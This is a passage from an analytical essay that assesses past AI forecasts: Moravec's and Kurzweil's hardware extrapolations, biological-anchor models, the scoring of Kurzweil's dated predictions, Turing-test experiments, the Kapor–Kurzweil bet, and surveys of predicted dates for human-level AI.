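The cause was that the doubling time for computing power per dollar grew longer. Moravec and Kurzweil had both seen it shrinking, and Moravec thought the graph hinted at further contractions. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, says computing power per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which means it doubles roughly every 20 months. With that rate and the 1998 starting point, the formula gives 2028 for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and 2041 for Kurzweil's.

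Moravec was right to distrust the engineers who repeatedly predicted the end of progress. In the mid-1970s they warned that components three micrometres across were near the limit, and in 1996 they said much the same of components a thirtieth of that size. Moravec expected a new kind of switch based on quantum interference to take over if silicon failed. Instead, heat stopped individual processors from getting much faster after about 2005, so manufacturers put more of them side by side.

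### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep falling because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that each stage of any evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage builds on, so progress is exponential. A process that works well also attracts more resources, so the rate of growth rises too. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. He counted five such technologies in computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and said that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and something else would take over.

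His evidence included a graph of 49 famous calculating machines, on which speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He also used the history of life and technology. The first cells took billions of years, the main steps of the Cambrian period tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, fire and the wheel tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web less than ten years.

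The choice of milestones can make history appear to accelerate. No unit of measurement makes the first cell and the World Wide Web steps of the same size, and people know far more about recent events, so they list more of them. The gaps on the list shrink towards the present, whatever the real pace was. Somebody writing in 1900, with the railway, the telegraph and the telephone fresh in mind, could have drawn a similar curve that rose steeply in 1900.

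Kurzweil's best-known figures also lack a unit. He said the rate of progress doubles every decade, so people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in only 25 years. The total is 100 years if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). If the rate grows smoothly, the total is 67. Nobody can check either number against the world, because nobody can say what a year of progress is.

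Armstrong and colleagues searched for evolutionary biologists or cosmologists who agreed with the law and found none. They also asked whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed complex life by many millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have prevented the Renaissance. If the law would have held despite such events, much of what specialists believe about evolution and societies is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the law is best read as a literary device.

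They are less critical of the part about computing, which has a unit of measurement and a good record. They found it hard to imagine a different history of the past half-century in which it would have failed. That test supports continued growth but not any particular doubling time. The strong version of the law, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, has failed for speed per dollar, which Kurzweil called the most appropriate measure to track.

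Kurzweil has a better case if one counts everything that goes into AI. Genewein's essay estimates that effective compute (raw computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade, partly because investors have put so much money into hardware. This fits Kurzweil's description of a process that attracts more resources because it works. But ten years of growth in one industry does not support a law that also covers the Cambrian period.

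### Does enough hardware produce intelligence?

Kurzweil admitted in the Edge interview that the software was the more controversial part. Moravec supported his case for the power of hardware by comparing chess with the rest of AI. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but those that AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions a second. Money was short and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Chess was the exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs went from dreadful to world champion.

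After 1990 the machines available to researchers doubled in power every year, and researchers began to make progress on problems that had long been stalled. At 10 million instructions a second, programs could read most printed text using features that programmers had designed by hand. Above 100 million, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The comparison with chess is a good one, though chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which made it easier than most problems in AI.

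Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has since supplied much stronger evidence. The basic training method was well known by the late 1980s, but its results became impressive only when people used far more data and far faster machines. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had much the same design as the company's previous language model but was about a hundred times larger, and it could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats it as the decisive public evidence that the "Moravec-Legg-Kurzweil" view was right. At the very least, it settles Moravec's old argument with McCarthy about whether the computers of the 1970s were powerful enough, since they could not have stored such a network, let alone trained it.

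Hardware alone was not enough. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, and the fastest supercomputers had passed Kurzweil's by 2013, but no human-level AI appeared. Moravec had said that nobody would use such expensive machines for this purpose, and hardly anybody did. Anyone who tried in 2005 would have lacked much of the text that later models learned from, as well as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Robotics is still short of data, which is one reason Moravec's paradox continues to hold for housework.

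The formula also leaves out training. It compares a working brain with a machine running a finished program, but someone has to produce that program first. Training GPT-3, which was far from human-level, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A home computer that matched Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about a hundred years to do it.

Moravec had already described the solution. He expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, then copy the results into any number of cheap robots. Developers now do much the same with language models. Moravec didn't see that copying undermined his point about the twenty-million-dollar machine. A computer too expensive to justify for one artificial worker is worth buying if it produces a program that can run in a million copies.

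Once companies understood this, the price of computing no longer determined when AI would take off. On the Limitless Podcast, Patel cited estimates that developers have increased the computing used to train the leading models about fourfold every year for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. Falling prices, which let a dollar buy 1.5 times as much computing each year, account for a factor of only 58. Most of the rest came from spending more. Better training algorithms added a further gain of three to six times a year, according to Genewein's essay. Moravec and Kurzweil were right that AI would take off when computing became abundant, but their dates look good partly because other growth made up for what their curve left out.

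### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model that tried to supply the missing parts. She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological "anchors" to estimate how much computation training would need. The lowest was the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems have performed in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Other estimates, between these two, were for training a network about as capable as the brain with 2020 methods. She then forecast hardware prices, algorithmic progress and budgets, and estimated the probability that somebody could afford the training in each year.

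This range is so wide that the date remains uncertain even though it depends on the logarithm of the computation required. Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ takes 56 doublings, which is more than a century at two years each. The date therefore depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets, and Cotra had to assign the weights by judgement.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists her results. She put the chance that the necessary computing would be affordable at about 8 per cent by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Overall, she gave even odds of transformative AI by 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to 2040.

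Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, credits the model with foreseeing the boom and the importance of scale, but finds its date no longer plausible when most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. One cause was that algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed. She expected better methods to halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years, or a factor of about 16 in a decade. At threefold a year, the low end of Genewein's range, the factor is 59,000. Cotra abandoned her original forecast within two years, though it has not been proved wrong, since 2050 is a long way off and even odds allow for an early arrival.

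Some forecasters no longer base their calculations on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programming, and extrapolates that speed-up as effective compute grows until it reaches the level expected of a fully automated coder. This method relies on measurements of AI instead of a retina, but forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up is enough.

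## Kurzweil's dated predictions and who marks them

Kurzweil also used the growth of computing power to predict everyday life. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in enough detail for others to check. Volunteers have marked his predictions for 2009 and 2019, and Kurzweil has marked the 2009 set himself, so his record is the best measured of any individual forecaster in this field. His marks range from 7 to 94 per cent, depending on who did the marking.

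### Two rounds of volunteers

Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to mark them and nine did. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list, so even someone who stopped early had marked a random sample. One volunteer marked all 172 and another only ten.

*Assessing Kurzweil*, a blog post on the method, gives the volunteers' instructions. A statement had to be true in the United States by the end of 2011, a deadline that included Kurzweil's two extra years. The volunteers had to ask whether somebody who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They were told not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt and not to mark statements down for being trivial.

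In 2020 a second group of 34 volunteers marked 105 statements about 2019, this time with no extra years. They were told to ignore the effects of the pandemic. The shares for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Verdict | 2009 list (531 assessments) | 2019 list (3,078 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
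| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

These are shares of assessments, not of predictions. If the marks for each statement about 2019 are averaged and rounded to the nearest verdict, only 3 of the 105 statements are true and 32 are false. But averaging pulls verdicts towards the middle. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), a statement that 25 volunteers call true and five call false averages 1.67, which rounds to "weakly true". By either measure, failures far outnumbered successes.

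One volunteer supplied almost a third of the assessments for 2009, but giving each volunteer equal weight changes the shares by only about one percentage point. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, calling 41 per cent of the 2009 statements false and 16 per cent weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to mark, so their result is less reliable.

### Kurzweil's own marks

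In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in January of the same year he had counted only 108 predictions and put 102 of them, or 94 per cent, in those two groups.

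Kurzweil marked 12 predictions "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Lateness explains little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. Without those 12 he would still have 78 per cent, and the volunteers had already allowed him two extra years. Counting every "weakly false" and "cannot decide" in his favour raises the volunteers' total only to 68 per cent.

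Most of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets ordinary words. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct by counting the chips in phones, cameras and printers, and added that a chip with several cores contains several computers. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. He also marked his prediction that people would create most text by dictating it partially correct, though he conceded that they didn't.

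Kurzweil had a fair complaint about critics such as the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven predictions that seemed wrong. Seven failures out of 147 would be an excellent record. Marking the whole list would answer the complaint, and the volunteers set out to do that.

### One prediction under several rules

For 2009 Kurzweil predicted that "cables are disappearing" and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-distance wireless.

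| Marker | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | He had not said that cables would be gone, and wireless was spreading | Correct |
| The organiser of the volunteers, in a trial run | Wireless parts had become more common, but his own office was full of cables | Weakly true |
| A reader who marked the same trial | Wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones | False |
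| A software engineer marking in 2022 | Cables had not come close to disappearing even by then | False |

The four markers mostly agree on the facts. In 2009 plenty of desks had a wireless mouse, and nearly all had a wired display. The markers disagree about how much has to change before cables "are disappearing", and whether one wired item on the list makes the whole prediction false. A marker who split the prediction in two could call the first half true and the second half false. By the volunteers' test of profit, a manufacturer would have done well to move into wireless mice in 1999 but badly to stop making display cables, so "weakly true" seems about right.

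The trial run covered ten randomly chosen predictions. The organiser judged five of them true to some extent. One reader gave Kurzweil four out of the same ten, and the reader listed in the table gave him one or two.

### A stricter marker

The engineer in the table marked predictions by several people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out predictions too vague to judge and took the rest as written. If a prediction joined two claims with "and", both had to be true. A near miss counted as a miss, and a prototype did not count as a technology in use. By these rules Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent.

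For comparison, he marked nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge had made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and gave them 4½ points. He thought Yegge did better because he knew his subject in depth, whereas the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. That explanation may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because he chose Yegge after recalling that his predictions had been accurate.

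The 7 per cent is probably too low. It comes from a Wikipedia summary of Kurzweil's predictions, which often combines several claims in one item, and the rule about "and" then makes a hit very unlikely. The prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019 failed because genetic algorithms were not. The engineer also left a few items unchecked, reasoning that they would make no difference to such a low score. But some of the hits were unremarkable, such as the prediction that the world economy would not have collapsed by 2019, which could be made without a law of accelerating returns.

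### How hard the list was

Unremarkable predictions that came true are a problem for the volunteers' figures too. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers marked these as two separate statements. One volunteer, commenting on the results in a second post titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, said he had marked the first false and the second true. He therefore gave Kurzweil credit for one of the two statements, although nobody had built the intelligent roads.

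The 172 statements also amount to far fewer than 172 separate tests. Many of them follow from computers getting smaller and cheaper, so they tend to come true or fail together.

It is hard to say whether the volunteers were biased for or against Kurzweil. The organiser recruited them from LessWrong, an internet forum whose members take a strong interest in AI, and from a forum on futurology, so they were probably friendlier to his ideas than most people. But they may have missed products that already existed, which would have lowered his score. One reader suggested showing them Kurzweil's own arguments and seeing how many verdicts changed. Another suggested giving some markers the opposite of each prediction, for instance that a technology would not be common. If markers were lenient, the percentages agreeing with each version would add up to more than 100.

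The most serious gap is that nobody else's predictions from 1999 were scored in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues call 42 per cent impressive because the predictions were often specific, but they admit that this impression is subjective. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, reports a scoring of mid-20th-century science-fiction writers on their nonfiction predictions, which "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Those writers predicted different things over different periods, so their scores don't show how an informed engineer would have done with Kurzweil's questions. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed comparing him with a psychic whose 1998 book of dated predictions included a cure for most cancers by 2008. That comparison would at least show how many predictions on a long list can come true by luck.

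### Software did better than bodies

A commenter on the *Assessing Kurzweil* results observed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. By about 2019, for example, speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use, which few people in 1999 would have expected from the methods then available.

Kurzweil's worst predictions about computing concerned virtual reality. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of his statements about 2019, and they judged all five false. The organiser attributed much of the poor result to virtual reality. According to Slashdot, the failed predictions included phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller might seem to be in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil also expected lattices of carbon nanotubes to replace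 silicon as the main material for computing, but chips are still made of silicon in December 2026.

Kurzweil predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) gives the actual figure for the United States as 78.9 years. The New Atlantis quotes his prediction that advances in computing would have brought continued economic expansion by 2009, but that was a year of deep recession.

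A likely reason for the difference is that faster chips improve a speech recogniser almost directly, because it can use a larger model and more data. They do much less for a glove that has to push back against the wearer's fingers, or for a drug trial that has to run long enough to show whether patients survive. Kurzweil treated life expectancy as another exponential trend. He wrote in 2001 that it was rising by almost half a year every year, but the gain in the United States was about 0.2 years.

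Some of his medical claims can't be marked right or wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes a chapter in which a fictional woman from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have eliminated most cancers as major killers, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict that. If the drugs had worked, readers would have remembered the passage as a prediction.

### Right but late

Kurzweil argues that being wrong by a few years hardly matters when his critics said that something would take centuries or never happen. His example is the Turing test, which he expects a computer to pass by 2029. If one passed in 2033 instead, he would lose a bet but still regard his vision as essentially correct.

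For hardware this is reasonable. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, which was only three doublings short, and IBM's Sequoia reached the predicted speed in 2012.

Calling Kurzweil's lists "late" as a whole could mean that everything arrives ten years after his date, or that everything takes twice as long as he expected, counting from 1999.

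| Kurzweil's date | If everything is ten years late | If everything takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

We can't use the 2009 list to distinguish between these, because both give 2019. The 2019 list would separate them, but neither of its new dates has arrived. In December 2026, we can look at how far individual predictions have progressed.

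| Prediction for 2019 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | True of neural networks by 2019; still false of genetic algorithms |
| Computers make their own art and music | True, about three to five years late |
| People begin to have deep relationships with automated personalities | True; common only since the early 2020s |
| People talk and gesture to computers instead of using keyboards | False; many people talk to them, but keyboards remain standard |
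| Most learning happens through software with simulated teachers | False, though many students use chatbots |
| Computers do most of the driving | False; driverless taxis run in several cities |

The delays vary. Neural networks arrived on time and computer art a few years late, while automated driving is at least seven years late and far from finished. Language models and other large neural networks made nearly all the successes possible, so one advance accounts for several of them.

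More of the predictions on a list like this tend to come true as time passes, because most of the technologies will stay in use once they arrive. "Right but late" would be a real defence only if Kurzweil said how late and the new date held. A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. He expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019, and for a while in 2020 they did, because of the pandemic.

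The defence fails for life expectancy on any reading. At a gain of 0.2 years per year, life expectancy would take about a century to rise from 79 to 100. In a related prediction in 2001, Kurzweil expected medicine to be adding more than a year of life expectancy every year by 2011. By 2016, 15 years later, he had postponed that date by 18 years, to 2029.

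## Turing's forecast, Kurzweil's bet and the tests of conversation

Kurzweil has bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Turing set a date of about 2000 for his own forecast, which required much less of the machine.

### What Turing expected and why

Turing described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players. In the first version, a man pretends to be a woman, and the interrogator must identify the real woman. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's standard was whether interrogators would guess wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

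Turing's forecast for about 2000 set a lower bar than passing the test. A computer with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits had to leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, which means fooling at least three interrogators in ten. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this figure is part of the forecast, not the pass mark. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted by Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Turing said a real pass would take "at least 100 years".

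Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of the storage held visual memories, so he expected 10⁹ to be enough for conversation, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, so he didn't expect speed to be a problem.

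The hard part was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". They would write roughly 10⁹ digits by hand, enough to fill the machine's store.

Turing hoped it would be quicker to program a simple "child machine" and then teach it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. This is a good description of how developers now make language models, but he badly underestimated their size. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that later did well at the imitation game, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed.

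### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, the first famous conversation program, in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for a keyword and turned the user's statement into a question, so "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test. PARRY, a program from the 1970s, imitated a paranoid patient, and researchers tested whether people could tell it from real patients. Strange replies are easier to excuse in both roles, because therapists often answer with a question and paranoid patients may ignore what they are asked.

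From 1991 to 2019 the annual Loebner Prize gave a bronze medal to the best program entered. It also offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges in the three-player game, but nobody ever won that money. A program could fool 30 per cent of judges and still miss the $25,000, so the lack of a winner doesn't quite prove that Turing's forecast failed in 2000. At the first contest, five of the ten judges took Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist for a person, but the judges had to keep to a set topic, which made the game much easier for the machine than Turing's version. No program is known to have fooled 30 per cent of judges in unrestricted conversation by 2000.

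In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a contest held by the University of Reading, as The Daily Dot reported. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed Turing's test for the first time. Temtsin and colleagues object that he had mistaken Turing's forecast for a pass mark. They also suspect that the judges made allowances because Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

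Their first objection refutes the claim that Goostman passed the test, but it leaves open whether Goostman fulfilled the forecast. It met the forecast's numbers 14 years late. But it is doubtful that it played the game "so well", in Turing's phrase, because its character gave it an excuse for not understanding the questions.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported much better evidence. Jones and Bergen later published it with a longer follow-up as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a machine on a split screen before deciding which was human. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

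The researchers gave some models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as the rules and recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
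|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human. They included ELIZA to check that a 50 per cent result would not just mean that everybody was guessing. Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they could tell people from machines when the difference was obvious. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the actual person more often than chance would predict.

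The persona made a large difference, but using one is hardly cheating, since any program needs instructions and the human players could play any character they liked. It does limit what the result shows. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what appearing human requires.

ELIZA's score also shows how low Turing's threshold was, since a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of it among the online workers. Some of them judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. An interrogator in 2000 would not have expected that, so the score does not show that ELIZA nearly fulfilled the forecast on time.

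### Longer games and other languages

Because five minutes is short for two conversations, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games lasting fifteen minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. ELIZA and LLaMa both did worse than they had against online workers in the short games, as would be expected if extra time helps the interrogator, but interrogators still chose LLaMa at least as often as the real person.

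Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 36 of their 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, taking about fourteen minutes on average. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Their data don't support this, since the length of a game had no detectable effect on accuracy, though an effect would have been hard to detect with only one wrong answer. More likely, the results differ because Temtsin and colleagues used an older model and told it to answer in formal language. Models without a good persona also did badly in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

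The New Zealand researchers also ran Turing's man-and-woman game. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. If that figure holds elsewhere, GPT-4.5 with its persona comfortably meets Turing's own standard and GPT-5 just about does.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, a language with much less training text than English. They let the model write its own persona. After 36 games, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on style, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions while also answering somebody else's. With so few games, judges who are right 60 per cent of the time on average could easily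 produce an even split.

Speech is still harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time. Turing had excluded voices from his test, so this result doesn't count against his forecast.

Turing's forecast was false in 2000 and came true 23 or 25 years late, depending on the evidence one accepts. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported that some versions of GPT-4 beat the 30 per cent figure in a game with a single hidden player, and the three-player results came in 2025. The machines were also far larger than he said they would need to be. But if Jones and Bergen's results count as a full pass, it came at least 27 years earlier than he estimated in 1952.

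### The bet for 2029

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor argued that an interrogator may bring up anything in human experience, and that people learn most of what they know by living. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody can put it fully into words, so a machine could not get it from books. Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain and thought the resulting machines could learn by reading.

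The evidence so far is mostly against Kapor. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a model, probably because people have written so much about experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. But Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Kurzweil's reasoning was not entirely right either. Language models did learn by reading, as he expected, but they did not come from reverse-engineering the brain.

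The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are far stricter than those of any experiment so far. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of conversation in a single trial. A session has at least three trials. The computer must do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

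A machine that fooled each judge 30 per cent of the time, as in Turing's forecast, would meet the first condition in only about one trial in five. Two hours is 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's short game, which gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, or to teach the candidate a new game and see how it plays. The judges need not be experts, but a committee of three chooses them. Each side has one member on it, and both sides must accept the third. Kapor's representative can therefore press for judges who know how language models fail.

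Neither man thought Goostman had settled the matter. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and expected many dubious claims before a program really passed. The bet is still open in December 2026. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that Kurzweil stands by his predicted date and says it may be conservative. The Metaculus forecasting question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) has shown an 85 per cent chance that he will win.

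### Does passing show intelligence?

The usual objection to such tests is that people are easy to fool and readily see a mind in a simple program. Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave the machines an easy test, making small talk in 61 per cent of games and probing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions, but few tried either.

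A more damaging finding is that GPT-4o without a persona scored no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o can write software and explain a tax form, which ELIZA can't, so the scores don't rank machines by intelligence. Part of the reason is that a clever machine has to hide what it can do to pass as human, as Turing knew. In his sample dialogue, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by a hundred.

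Turing defended the test by arguing that a machine might think and still fail, but that this needn't worry us if a machine plays well. This defence requires the game to be hard enough that only an intelligent machine could win, and examiners can always make it harder by allowing more time, choosing expert judges or paying judges for right answers. Wellyanto and colleagues had a system imitate one person, using ten years of that person's messages. The interrogators were the person's friends and colleagues, and the system fooled them in 7 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to show much either way.

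A harder test answers the complaint about gullible judges. To pass under the rules of the bet, a machine would need to learn, remember and reason in conversation, which most people would call intelligence in any other setting. Whether it would also understand what it was saying is a separate question.

### Educated opinion

Turing also forecast that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Because this is a forecast about opinion, a poll is the right way to test it, even though Turing began the same paper by dismissing as absurd the idea of using a Gallup poll to find out whether machines think. No pollster seems to have asked educated people this question in 2000 and again recently, so the evidence is indirect.

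By 2000 the forecast had come true in casual speech, where anyone could say that a chess program was "thinking" about its move. But many people would have contradicted a serious claim that machines think, and many still do. In 2026 Temtsin and colleagues put the word "think" in quotation marks when they described what others say about language models. The forecast cannot be judged, because it was right on one reasonable reading and wrong on the other.

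## What surveys, tournaments and sceptics' scorecards show

People remember Simon, Minsky and Kurzweil partly because their predictions were bold, so their records are a poor guide to how well forecasters in general have done. Fairly gathered collections of forecasts are a better guide, especially when everyone answers the same questions and the criteria for judging the answers are fixed in advance.

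### Ninety-five dates

The largest early collection of predictions came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it by searching the online literature, where they found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala converted each of the 95 statements into a single year. Over a third of those years fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Even excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years, so two randomly chosen predictors would typically disagree by decades. Armstrong and colleagues saw no sign that the dates were converging.

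One explanation for predictions of about twenty years is that the date is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon. Another, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. If so, older people should predict a shorter wait, but in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero.

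A spreadsheet error also led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts' dates looked the same as everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the date, taking the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good therefore appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

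Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the person's field, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers seem to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts puts the median date at 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. But those medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, respectively. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose it as a career, so the gap doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

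Muehlhauser warns against drawing any strong conclusion from the collection. The cleaned-up version has 65 forecasts, and about 70 per cent of them come from three narrow groups. Five are by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different dates.

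People who volunteer a date for AI also tend to give an earlier one than people who are surveyed. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found a gap of roughly a decade. The early public statements fit this pattern. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median wait in the whole collection. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, all six would fall below the median only one time in 64. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds no such optimism in a larger early survey, from 1972, that Michie reported.

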